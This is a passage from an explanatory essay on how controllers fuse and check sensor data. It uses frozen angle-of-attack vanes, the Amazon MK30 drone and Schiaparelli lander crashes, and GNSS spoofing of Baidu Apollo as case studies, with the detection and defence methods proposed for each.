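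If the air data unit reports a broken sensor circuit, MCAS keeps operating on the remaining sensor without a comparison. This is reasonable because the report identifies which sensor to ignore, while a disagreement between the two sensors does not. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

Two MAX sensors that froze at the same angle would pass the comparison. Boeing also changed MCAS to activate only if the measured angle moves from below its threshold to above it during manual flight with the flaps up. That helps because a frozen reading doesn't move, but the threshold varies with Mach number and could in principle fall below the frozen value, as AlphaProt did on Lufthansa 1829. Boeing therefore also limited the damage from a false activation by allowing MCAS only one command per high-angle event and requiring it to stop while the pilots still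 have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.

### How many sensors for which guarantee

A controller with one sensor has no other measurement to check it against. With two, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong, and with three it can outvote one bad sensor. Satcom Guru (2019), an aviation blog, cited the XL Airways crash as evidence that a third sensor doesn't solve the problem if two fail together. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out the general limits of voting, and each result depends on an assumption about how many sensors are wrong.

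If at most *f* of 2*f* + 1 sensors are wrong, the median lies within the range of the correct readings. When the readings are sorted, the median has *f* readings on each side. If the median is wrong, at most *f* − 1 of the others are wrong, so each side contains at least one correct reading. The correct sensors must be measuring the same quantity at the same time.

In Keith Marzullo's method, published in 1990, each sensor gives a range that contains the true value if the sensor is working. With *n* sensors and at most *f* wrong, the controller finds the points that lie in at least *n* − *f* of the ranges and takes the span from the lowest to the highest of these points. The true value lies in every correct range, so it must lie in this span.

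With numbers like those from Lufthansa 1829, the method gives a wrong result if the designer assumes too few faulty sensors. Suppose each sensor is accurate to within 1°, two have frozen at 4.5° and the third correctly reads 1.5°. If the designer assumes at most one sensor is wrong, the result is a range of 3.5° to 5.5°, which excludes the true angle but looks as precise as a result from healthy sensors. If the designer allows for two wrong sensors, the range is 0.5° to 5.5°. That includes the true angle, but it also spans a 4.2° threshold, so the controller can't tell whether to activate the protection.

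When several computers have to agree on a value, a faulty one can send different values to the others, which is called a Byzantine fault. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that if messages are unsigned, reaching agreement despite *f* faulty computers takes at least 3*f* + 1 computers in total. Suppose computer C sends 4° to A and 20° to B. When A and B exchange the values they received, A can't tell whether C sent two different values or B is misreporting. With a fourth computer, the three working ones can exchange what C sent them and apply the same rule to the same three reports. The proof assumes that messages arrive within a known time. Signatures reduce the number of computers needed, because B can then forward proof of what C sent.

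A controller can also combine sensors that measure different things, such as position and speed, if it has a model of how the machine moves. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi showed in 2014 that such a controller can reconstruct the true state only if an attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Some machines tolerate fewer than that, because to withstand *q* attacked sensors, the controller must still be able to determine the state after losing any 2*q* of them. A robot with four speed sensors and one position sensor can't tolerate even one attacked sensor, since the two it loses could include the position sensor, and speed alone can't establish where it started. The basic result assumes an accurate linear model, negligible noise and an attacker who keeps to the same sensors.

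### What a shared cause does to the odds

A common cause can make the assumed number of faults far too low. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in 100 million, because there are three possible pairs:

3 × (1/10,000)² = 0.00000003

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables the others as well. That alone has a probability of:

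0.05 × 1/10,000 = 0.000005

The total is about 5 in a million, nearly 170 times the original 3 in 100 million. Adding two more identical sensors would cut the independent part to about 1 in 100 billion, since three of the five would then have to fail, but the shared 5 in a million would remain. To cut the shared part to 3 in 100 million, engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction from 5 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

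The shared failures are also harder to detect. Sensors that fail independently usually end up at different values, so comparing them can reveal the fault. But vanes that freeze in a steady cruise stop at similar angles because they were measuring nearly the same airflow.

The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but the A320 family has a long record of sensors failing together. Bureau Veritas' directive *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991) warned that two sensors reading a falsely high angle could trigger a nose-down command. *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (pacinolove, 2012), posted to a pilots' forum that December, reproduces an Airbus bulletin about an aircraft whose angle-of-attack probes all became blocked during a climb. Regulators ordered airlines to replace the sensors' conical mounting plates with flat ones, according to a rule summary from the US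 Department of Transportation. The Lufthansa sensors froze in November 2014. The manufacturer examined all three and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the freezing.

### Catching sensors that agree and are wrong

Designers can reduce the shared fraction by using sensors of different makes, or sensors that work on different principles. Two makes of vane may have different seals and heaters, so the same rinse is less likely to block both, but they still sit in the same icy air. Different designs also respond at different speeds and have different errors, so the tolerance threshold has to be wider. Airlines also have to stock and test more kinds of part.

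A frozen-value test, which rejects a sensor whose value has stayed constant for too long, is cheaper because it needs only software. Both Lufthansa sensors had been constant for more than six minutes before the dive, so a rule that rejected any sensor that changed by less than, say, 0.1° in a minute would have flagged them while the autopilot was still flying. The same rule could reject a healthy vane in very smooth air. To avoid that, the test can require evidence that the angle should have changed, such as a turn or a change in speed. But then it can't detect a vane that froze in steady cruise until the aircraft manoeuvres, when the protection may already be needed. The test also misses a mis-calibrated sensor like Lion Air's, which moves normally, and a spoofed sensor whose false values vary slightly.

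A check against physics can find some of these errors. In level flight the wing must carry the aircraft's weight, and it needs a smaller angle of attack when the dynamic pressure, the push of the oncoming air, is higher. Dynamic pressure grows with air pressure and with the square of the Mach number. On Flight 1829 it rose by roughly 64 per cent between the start of the dive, near 31,000 feet at Mach 0.675, and the level flight afterwards, at 27,000 feet and Mach 0.79. The aircraft's weight had barely changed, so the angle must have dropped markedly, and the two sensors that still read 4.5° had to be wrong.

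This check depends on the weight, the airspeed and the condition of the wing, and ice can distort the airspeed reading and change the wing. Airspeed has the same voting problem as angle of attack. *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC* (2011), apparently a page from an Airbus manual, warns that if two airspeed readings drift together, the computers will reject the correct third one. A physics check must also be able to change what the controller does, but on the XL Airways flight the weight comparison only produced a message.

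Airbus has since added monitoring of this general kind. Regulators required A320-family operators to install computer standard L97+, which the US Department of Transportation says is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several at once. An anonymous reply to Rocket3837 (2023) on a pilots' forum says it compares each sensor with the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, but this is unconfirmed. On the A330, the interim software that removed the 1.2-second hold after Flight 72 also monitors each sensor's consistency over time, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*.

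The remaining option is to disable the function when the sensors disagree, as Boeing did, instead of choosing which one to trust. In the example above, one of the three sensors fails on about 3 flights in 10,000, so disabling the function after any disagreement would turn it off that often. Majority voting keeps the function running on nearly all of those flights, but on about 5 flights in a million the function can act on a false value.

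Whether to disable a function when its sensors disagree depends on how well the machine manages without it. The MAX flies normally without MCAS except in rare conditions, and the alert that announces its loss requires no action from the crew, so disabling it does little harm. Stall protection matters more on an Airbus, but pilots can still fly the aircraft without it. Airbus's emergency procedure of December 2014 disabled that protection by having crews switch off two of the three air data units, and EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day. On XL Airways 888T, a clear warning that the protection was unavailable would have given the crew a reason to abandon the check.

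A rule that disables the function when sensors disagree can't trigger unless at least one reading differs from the others. In the case behind the 2012 bulletin, all the probes were blocked. If blocked probes stop at similar angles, only a test for frozen values or a comparison with what physics predicts can detect the fault.

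## Amazon's delivery drones and the Schiaparelli lander: false evidence of landing

Controllers use their estimates to steer and to decide when one phase of a journey ends and the next begins. A drone should stop its propellers once it has landed, and a spacecraft has to shut off its engines when it is about to touch down. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones stopped their propellers about 60 metres above the ground. Eight years earlier, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander shut off its engines 3.7 kilometres above Mars. In both cases the software relied on a false altitude, and the machines could not recover from the shutdown.

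### Two crashes in four minutes

Amazon's MK30 is a six-propeller drone that takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane and drops parcels from about 13 feet. On 16 December 2024 the company was testing new software for it at a range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article based partly on NTSB documents, reports that one drone delivered a package to a dummy house and flew back to its pad to land. At 217 feet (66 metres) it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Without air resistance, the falls would have lasted 3.7 and 3.4 seconds.

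In a one-sentence statement of cause, the NTSB attributed a loss of engine power to an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's copy of the accident record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ reported in *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) that the NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down".

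Bloomberg attributes the false altitude to the drone's lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. It reports that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and that light rain fell during the flights. However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The software update is well established as the cause, but rain's role is uncertain.

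### How an update can change the way a sensor fails

A lidar's software has to distinguish the ground's echo from weaker echoes off drops or dust. A more sensitive setting can help it detect dark ground from higher up, but it also lets in fainter echoes. If the software accepts an echo from a drop just below the drone as the ground, the measured distance falls to almost zero. DroneDJ reports that Amazon's update raised the lidar's sensitivity, which would fit this explanation, although the NTSB mentions neither sensitivity nor rain in its one-sentence statement of the cause.

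A software update can thus make a sensor fail in a new way even if its hardware hasn't changed. Safe flights with the old software are weak evidence that the new version is safe, so engineers need to repeat the tests in rain, dust and low sun. An update can also introduce the same fault in every drone in a fleet, so two crashes four minutes apart may not have been a coincidence. Amazon at least discovered the problem at a closed test site.

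Amazon paused commercial drone deliveries in January 2025 but said the crashes were not the primary reason. It had found that dust at its Arizona site could also interfere with altitude readings in what it called "extremely rare cases". The American regulator approved changes to the altitude-sensing system on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

### Schiaparelli: one second of rotation

Schiaparelli was a test of the technology for landing on Mars. It had no spare for its inertial measurement unit, which measured rotation and acceleration. The project had begun with redundant electronics but gave them up for lack of money. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the public version of the official inquiry's report, gives this sequence for 19 October 2016:

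| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The lander deploys its parachute |
| About a second later | It swings faster than the rotation sensor can measure |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and back shell |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, at about 3.7 km |
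| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |
| 14:48:05 | Planned time of landing |

The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, give the same order of events as the inquiry but place the release of the back shell three seconds earlier and the start of the thrusters one second earlier.

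The software tracked the lander's attitude, the direction in which it was pointing, by adding up its rotation:

new attitude = old attitude + rotation rate × time step

When the lander's rotation exceeded the sensor's limit, the sensor set a saturation flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning at exactly that limit, which Aboudan and colleagues put at 187.5° per second. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which would have added less than 3° to the estimated angle. It lasted a full second, so the software added about 187°. The lander was actually swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second, so most of its rotation cancelled out. The inquiry put the resulting error at about 165°, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

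This did no harm until the radar switched on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted it to an altitude using the estimated attitude. In simplified form:

altitude = measured distance × cosine of the tilt

With no tilt, a distance of 4,000 metres gives an altitude of 4,000 metres. With a tilt of 165°, whose cosine is −0.97, the same distance gives an altitude of about −3,900 metres, which is below the surface.

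The software compared the radar data with its own estimate, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. The designers had programmed it to accept the data anyway after that time, because the lander could not land without radar. They had assumed that any disagreement would come from the radar, so the software did not check whether its attitude estimate was wrong. The lander then released its parachute because the negative altitude was below the release limit.

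To decide when to stop the thrusters, the software used the lander's energy, which for each kilogram is:

energy = gravity × altitude + ½ × speed²

Schiaparelli's control program stopped the thrusters once the lander's combined kinetic and potential energy per kilogram fell below a threshold. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so an altitude of −3,600 metres contributes roughly −13,300 joules per kilogram. The lander would have had to fall at more than 160 metres per second to bring the total above zero, faster than its speed when it hit the ground. The thrusters therefore stopped as soon as the program allowed, after three seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that they should have run for 30 seconds and that the lander also activated its systems for operating on the ground.

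Nobody had tested how the rotation sensor behaved at saturation after its delivery, or recorded how long its saturation flag lasted. The test bench could not feed simulated motion to the sensor, and the main contractor, rather than the sensor's manufacturer, had written the mathematical model used in place of the sensor. Simulations before the flight had produced rotation rates above 150° per second, but the project assumed the sensor would not saturate because its parachute model left out the violent changes in a parachute's open area at supersonic speed. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

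### From a number to a conclusion

On Qantas Flight 72, the false angle moved the elevators for only a couple of seconds, so the pilots could recover. With the drones and the lander, a false altitude satisfied a yes-or-no test, which allowed an action that was hard or impossible to reverse. A correct altitude half a second later could help an MK30 only if it could restart its propellers and regain control before it hit the ground, and Schiaparelli had no way to reattach its parachute.

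Converting an altitude to a yes-or-no condition also hides impossible values. An altitude of −3,900 metres meets the condition "below the limit" just as one metre does, although no lander could be that far below the ground. Engineers can catch such errors by checking that the number is plausible before using it, or by requiring other evidence for the conclusion.

### Checking the number

A range check, which rejects impossible values, would have caught Schiaparelli's negative altitude, and the inquiry recommended one. It would probably not have helped the MK30, because the drone's false reading was near zero, which is normal after landing.

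How software responds to an impossible value also matters. If Schiaparelli's software had replaced the negative altitude with zero, the lander would still have released its parachute, since zero is also below the limit. A better check would have compared the estimated attitude with the radar data. The estimate showed the lander upside down, which would have pointed its antennas at the sky, but the radar was receiving echoes from the ground, so the estimate had to be wrong. The inquiry believed the lander could have worked out most of its attitude from the radar and might still have landed safely. That would have required a backup mode, which the designers had not provided.

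A controller can also check a new altitude estimate against recent ones. If an MK30's controller updates its altitude every 20 milliseconds and the value drops from 66 metres to zero in one update, the drone would have had to descend at 3,300 metres per second. Even in free fall from a hover, it would need 3.7 seconds to reach the ground, so the controller could refuse to register a landing before then. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended a similar test for future Mars landers, whose altitude cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second.

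This test detects only sudden errors, so it would miss a false altitude that fell at a normal landing speed. Correct readings can also jump, for example when a drone crosses the edge of a roof and the distance to the surface below changes by several metres. The controller can allow for this by comparing the jump with the drone's vertical motion, as measured by its inertial sensors, before it registers a landing. But inertial estimates drift, so the comparison becomes less reliable the longer the controller goes without a trustworthy altitude.

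Checking the descent against the planned timeline would also have exposed Schiaparelli's error. The lander's thrusters stopped 71 seconds before the expected landing, much too early for ordinary variations in the descent to explain.

### Evidence of contact

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor that might have prevented the crashes.

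Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that regulators had validated the design, and that the new drone was safer and more reliable than the old one. Kudrna also said that since the crashes the company has used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, but she declined to explain how they work.

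Under the rule Bloomberg describes, two working switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading at 66 metres. This is a strong argument for contact evidence in general, but it doesn't prove that an MK30 with switches would have survived, because its software might have combined the switch and lidar readings differently. Switches can also fail, and if mud jammed both in the pressed position, they would outvote a correct lidar. Requiring the lidar and at least one switch to agree would prevent that, but a drone with a faulty lidar might then keep its propellers turning after landing.

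A drone can also detect contact without a switch. In a hover, its propellers must carry its whole weight, while on the ground they can slow down without the drone sinking. *Land Detector Configuration*, a page in the manual for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, describes a detector that checks for low thrust and no vertical or horizontal movement. An MK30 hovering at 66 metres would have failed the thrust condition, regardless of its lidar readings.

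Contact sensors could not have served the same purpose on Schiaparelli, because its engines were meant to stop about two metres above the surface and let it drop onto a crushable base. It needed other evidence that it was close to the ground. The radar's raw distance reading would have been enough to show that it was not, because a radar two metres up cannot measure a distance of several kilometres unless its beam is almost horizontal.

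### Cutting power in stages

PX4's autopilot detects a landing in three stages: ground contact, maybe landed and landed. Each stage adds stricter conditions to the earlier ones, and all of them must hold for a set time, which was 0.35 seconds for the first stage in an older version of the manual. The autopilot leaves a stage as soon as one of its conditions fails. According to PX4's developers, a wrongly set hover thrust can trigger an early stage in mid-air, and the drone then "twitches" as its motors slow and immediately recover.

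Briefly cutting thrust is a reversible way to check whether a drone has landed. If a drone at 66 metres cut its thrust completely for half a second, it would fall about 1.2 metres. Its accelerometers would read almost zero during the fall, but would register the full force of gravity if the drone were on the ground. The controller could therefore restore power while the drone was still more than 60 metres up, provided that the motors respond quickly and the drone stays level. At a height of one metre, the same test would cause a hard landing, but little worse.

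A staged shutdown needs sound rules for missing data. In the older version of PX4's manual, a condition counts as met if the autopilot can't check it because a sensor is missing. This lets simple drones land without extra equipment, but losing a sensor also makes it easier for the autopilot to conclude that the drone has landed. A safer rule for a heavy drone would require other evidence in place of the missing sensor's data.

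The conclusion that a vehicle has landed can also go out of date. Auterion's *PX4 ROS 2 Interface Library* lets programs connected to the autopilot check whether the latest landing message arrived within a set time, 500 milliseconds by default. This detects a lost connection, but a new message may still be based on an old altitude.

For Schiaparelli, a brief test of the engines would have come too late, because the parachute was already gone. The lander needed an earlier stage in which the software could use the radar data for navigation but not yet for releasing the parachute. It had time for this, since a planned landing at 14:48:05 after a 30-second burn implies that the thrusters should have started at about 14:47:35, some 45 seconds after the lander actually released its parachute. Waiting alone would not have corrected the attitude, but it would have given a backup mode time to do so.

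### How much evidence is enough

The evidence a controller requires should depend on what each mistake would cost. If it is deciding whether to stop the propellers now or wait another second, stopping is the better choice only when:

chance of still being airborne < cost of waiting ÷ (cost of waiting + cost of a false stop)

Suppose that a fall from 60 metres is 100,000 times as bad as turning the propellers for one more second on a fenced pad. The controller should stop them only if the chance that the drone is still airborne is below about 1 in 100,000. Briefly reducing thrust while airborne might be only ten times as bad as waiting, so the controller could do that if the chance were below 1 in 11. The same evidence can therefore justify reducing thrust but not stopping the propellers.

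Repeated checks make this standard harder to meet, just as they multiplied the warehouse robot's false alarms. If a controller checked for a landing 50 times a second, and each check had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of falsely indicating one, about one ten-minute flight in four would have a false indication. Checking only during the landing phase would make false indications less frequent, but it would not have protected the first MK30, which had already begun to land.

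Waiting also has risks. A drone that doesn't detect that it has landed may keep trying to correct its position and tip over, and its propellers can injure anyone who comes near. The MK30's propellers are more exposed than those of the MK27, which Amazon had designed to land in customers' gardens. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2024) describes a contractor who came into contact with the turning propeller of an MQ-9A, a much larger drone, during a ground test. That accident wasn't caused by a failure to detect a landing, but the hazard is the same. Falling drones can also injure people. Five days after the Pendleton crashes, a drone from a light show in Orlando struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

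How long the drone should wait before stopping its propellers also depends on where it lands. On Amazon's own pad, staff can stay away for a few extra seconds, so waiting does almost no harm. But the MK30 can make what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which it looks for a clear spot after a fault or an unexpected obstacle. One did so in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 after clipping an internet cable in a customer's garden. A bystander may walk up to a drone that lands this way, which makes a quick shutdown more valuable, but people may also be underneath if it shuts down too early. Evidence of contact with the ground helps with both risks, because it lets the controller stop the propellers soon after landing without making a mid-air stop more likely.

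## Spoofed satellite positions: what a tolerance threshold lets through

The frozen vanes and false altitudes in the earlier cases came from faults, so the size of the errors was unrelated to the controller's thresholds. Someone who spoofs a satellite receiver can choose false positions close enough to the true one for the controller to accept them. The harm depends on how far each accepted reading moves the estimate and how quickly the other sensors correct it.

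A satellite receiver calculates its position and the exact time from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. GPS is the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS), and Galileo is the European one. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) point out in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* that civilian signals are weak and generally unauthenticated. A receiver can therefore mistake an imitation for the real signal.

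### How far one reading can move the estimate

Self-driving cars usually combine satellite positions with other sources. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied the positioning software of Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. A Kalman filter predicts the car's position from its inertial sensors, which deliver 200 measurements a second. A lidar program supplies a position five times a second by matching laser scans to a stored map, and the satellite receiver supplies one every second.

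With each lidar or satellite position, the filter moves its estimate by the gain times the residual, as the warehouse robot did. In one dimension, such as the car's distance from the lane centre, it calculates:

- gain: *K* = *P* ÷ (*P* + *R*)
- new variance = (1 − *K*) × *P*

Here *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the reading. A variance is the square of the typical error, so a variance of 0.01 square metres means a typical error of 10 centimetres.

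The chi-squared gate accepts the reading only if its residual *r* satisfies:

*r*² ÷ (*P* + *R*) ≤ 3.841

Shen and colleagues give 3.841 as the usual threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve and the filter has the right variances, it accepts 95 per cent of genuine readings and rejects the rest, which is about three a minute from a receiver that delivers one a second.

The square root of 3.841 is 1.96, so the largest residual the gate accepts is 1.96 × √(*P* + *R*). Multiplying that by the gain gives the farthest that one reading can move the estimate:

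| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction variance *P* | 0.0025 m² | 0.04 m² |
| Reading variance *R* | 0.01 m² | 0.01 m² |
| Gain *K* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest accepted residual | 0.22 m | 0.44 m |
| Largest shift from one reading | 0.04 m | 0.35 m |

The filter with the less certain estimate has a gate twice as wide, but a single false reading can move its estimate eight times as far. A gate that widens with uncertainty therefore protects the estimate least when the estimate is least certain. Designers accept this because a filter whose estimate has drifted in a tunnel must be able to correct it afterward. A fixed, narrow gate might reject every genuine satellite position after the tunnel.

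The gate also widens the longer the filter goes without a usable reading. Suppose the confident filter's motion errors add 0.01 square metres of variance per second. After ten seconds without an accepted reading, it would accept an error of 0.66 metres and move its estimate by up to 0.60 metres.

Accepting a false reading makes the filter more confident. In the unsure filter, the variance drops from 0.04 to 0.008 square metres. If a lidar reading with a variance of 0.01 then gives the true position, 0.35 metres from the new estimate, the filter rejects it because the gate has narrowed to 0.26 metres. A lidar reading with a larger stated variance, say 0.09, would pass but pull the estimate back by only 3 centimetres. The confident filter would accept the unspoofed lidar readings, and five of them would remove half of its 4-centimetre error before the next satellite position arrived.

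### Take-over in Baidu's Apollo

Shen and colleagues found the same effect in Apollo's software and called it take-over. They altered the satellite positions in recorded sensor data and searched for the values that moved the estimate the most. In a four-minute recording from Sunnyvale, California, even the worst values moved the estimate by less than 50 centimetres in 71 per cent of the short stretches they tested. A car must be about 90 centimetres off to leave a local road. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the largest error was 8 centimetres.

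Combining sensors therefore gave protection most of the time. In 14 per cent of the stretches from Sunnyvale, however, the error exceeded two metres. It grew exponentially, and the filter eventually rejected the correct lidar positions as outliers. This happened mainly when the filter's estimate or the lidar program's match with the map was uncertain.

The team then designed an attack, FusionRipper, that exploits these periods, and tested it on six recordings. It pushed the car off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts on every recording and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3 per cent. Those rates are for the attack settings that worked best on each recording. With settings chosen from other recordings, the average rates were 84.2 and 80.7 per cent.

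All these rates come from recorded data. The team also made a simulated car hit a barrier, but it never spoofed a real car. Apollo was the only production-grade system it could test, and the results are weak evidence about Apollo's current software or other companies' cars. The mechanism is a more lasting concern because it follows from how a Kalman filter weighs its inputs. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites FusionRipper and a 2025 attack, Ghost Navigator, as evidence that numerical agreement between sensors may not be enough.

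### Adding up small residuals

A gate judges each reading separately, so it can accept a long run of residuals that all point the same way. A cumulative sum test, known as CUSUM, adds them up:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + |*r*| − *b*)

|*r*| is the size of the residual and *b* is an allowance for ordinary noise. The controller raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold. In the confident filter above, honest residuals average about 9 centimetres. With an allowance of 12 centimetres and a threshold of 50, a steady residual of 17 centimetres would pass the gate every time but set off the alarm at the eleventh reading.

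A steady residual of 12 centimetres would never trigger the alarm. When the filter's estimate has low uncertainty and the gain is 0.2, each such reading moves the estimate by 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 centimetres. At one reading a second, this adds up to 1.4 metres a minute if no other sensor corrects it. If the uncertainty stayed high, with a gain of 0.8, the estimate would drift by 5.8 metres a minute. Lowering the allowance would reduce the drift, but ordinary noise would cause more false alarms.

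In the company preprint *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, Baweja (2026) found this weakness in a recording of a real attack. At JammerTest 2024, a trial in Norway, a spoofed signal pulled a commercial receiver's clock off by about 1.01 milliseconds. The receiver still reported that its time was accurate to 51 nanoseconds or better, about 20,000 times smaller than the actual error. A CUSUM test that compared the clock with its predicted behaviour raised the alarm only after the error reached 993 microseconds, because the receiver kept adjusting its clock to the false signal and the prediction moved with it.

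Comparing the satellites with one another worked much better. In normal conditions, the clock errors calculated from different satellites agreed to within about 22 nanoseconds. The imitation signals were less consistent, and their disagreement crossed a 110-nanosecond threshold about four minutes before the clock reached its full error. Perfectly consistent imitation signals would have passed this check.

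Residuals also grow for harmless reasons. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a test that compared satellite and inertial measurements on three phones. Strong spoofing pushed the residuals above the threshold on all three, but reflected and weak signals also raised them. A threshold low enough to detect subtler spoofing would therefore cause false alarms among tall buildings.

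Sabir and colleagues try to separate the two by looking at how the residual changes. They calculate the residual by comparing the distance between consecutive satellite positions with the distance implied by the car's own motion sensors. A neural network receives the residual, its change since the last step and the change in that change. On two real-world datasets, it achieved F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. In the second dataset, it detected both transitions from normal driving to an attack within four steps.

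Two transitions are too few to establish how quickly the detector responds. Its false alarm rate in daily use is also uncertain. If an F1 score of 0.95 reflects equal shares of misses and false alarms, one alarm in 20 is false in data with many attacks. A much larger share of alarms would be false on ordinary roads, where attacks are rare. The method also assumes that the attacker can't control the motion sensors.

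A controller can instead cap the total correction that satellite positions may make in a given time, whatever the size of each residual. A cap of 10 centimetres in any ten seconds would limit the drift to 60 centimetres a minute, even in the filter with high uncertainty. The cap also slows recovery from errors that spoofing didn't cause. A car that left a tunnel with its estimate two metres off would need more than three minutes to correct it, unless the designer lifted the cap whenever the lidar confirmed the correction. Because a cap only slows the drift, the car still needs a reference that the spoofer doesn't control.

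### Checking against the lane

On most roads, lane markings provide such a reference. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) calculate the car's distance from the lane centre once from the fused position and a map, and again from camera images of the lane lines. If a spoofer shifts the fused position to the right, the car steers left to compensate, and the two distances diverge.

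In normal driving they differed by less than 0.6 metres. The team's CUSUM test, with an allowance of 0.6 metres and a threshold of 0.1, detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks on four recordings before the car touched a lane line, with no false alarms. A detector that instead predicted the car's motion from its steering and speed did little better than guessing. On one recording with many curves, its motion model was off by more than a metre within a second.

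The perfect score calls for some caution because the team tuned the test on the same recordings. No car had left its lane in them, so the team calculated what the camera would have seen if one had. It then got the same result on a 25-kilometre night drive, with 98 attacked and 98 normal segments, but again added the attack after recording.

An attacker who knew the test could shift the car by 0.7 metres, the sum of the allowance and the threshold, without setting off the alarm. The attacker could increase the shift to 1.29 metres by striking when the camera's own error was unusually large. The team counted a shift of 1.3 metres as a successful attack on a local road.

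The check doesn't work where there are no lane markings, including in most intersections. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts (0.8 per cent) succeeded in such places. The share is low because a FusionRipper attacker can't choose where the filter becomes unsure, but a different attack might not have this limitation. The team also left out attackers who deceive the camera and the satellite receiver at the same time. Other proposals compare satellite positions with mobile networks or secured roadside equipment. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) notes that such methods often depend on communication links, infrastructure or well-chosen thresholds.

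Detecting the attack wasn't enough to stop the car safely. When the car braked but kept steering by the fused position, it still went more than 1.9 metres off centre in over 75 per cent of cases on one motorway recording. Braking from motorway speed took about seven seconds, and the false position kept moving during that time. The team's alternative is to steer by a blend of the two sources while braking, giving less weight to whichever has recently shown the larger deviation from the lane centre. With this method, the car stopped inside its lane in every case.

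The researchers also tried the defence on a car-sized test vehicle in a car park, at up to 4 metres per second. The vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre, but strayed more than 2 metres without the defence. They added the false positions in software and took the lane lines from a map, so the experiment tested the steering and braking but not the camera.

### Authenticating the signal

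All these checks start after the receiver has calculated a false position. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) works earlier, by adding cryptographic codes to the data that the satellites broadcast, such as their orbits and clock corrections. A satellite reveals the key to each code only after sending the code, so a forger can't produce a valid code in time. The receiver then uses the key to verify the data. It needs a roughly correct clock of its own to check that the key was still secret when the data arrived.

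OSNMA protects the content of a satellite's message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. A genuine message that arrives a microsecond late makes the satellite appear 300 metres farther away. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers replayed genuine signals. In one of these experiments, the target receiver used OSNMA.

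Another Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service, authenticates the signal itself, and *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) offers a simulator for it. Receivers that combine Galileo with unauthenticated GPS signals will also need a rule for when the two conflict. Baweja rightly calls OSNMA complementary to checks inside the receiver, since OSNMA rules out forged messages and the internal checks can catch some replayed ones.

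### Airliners and ships

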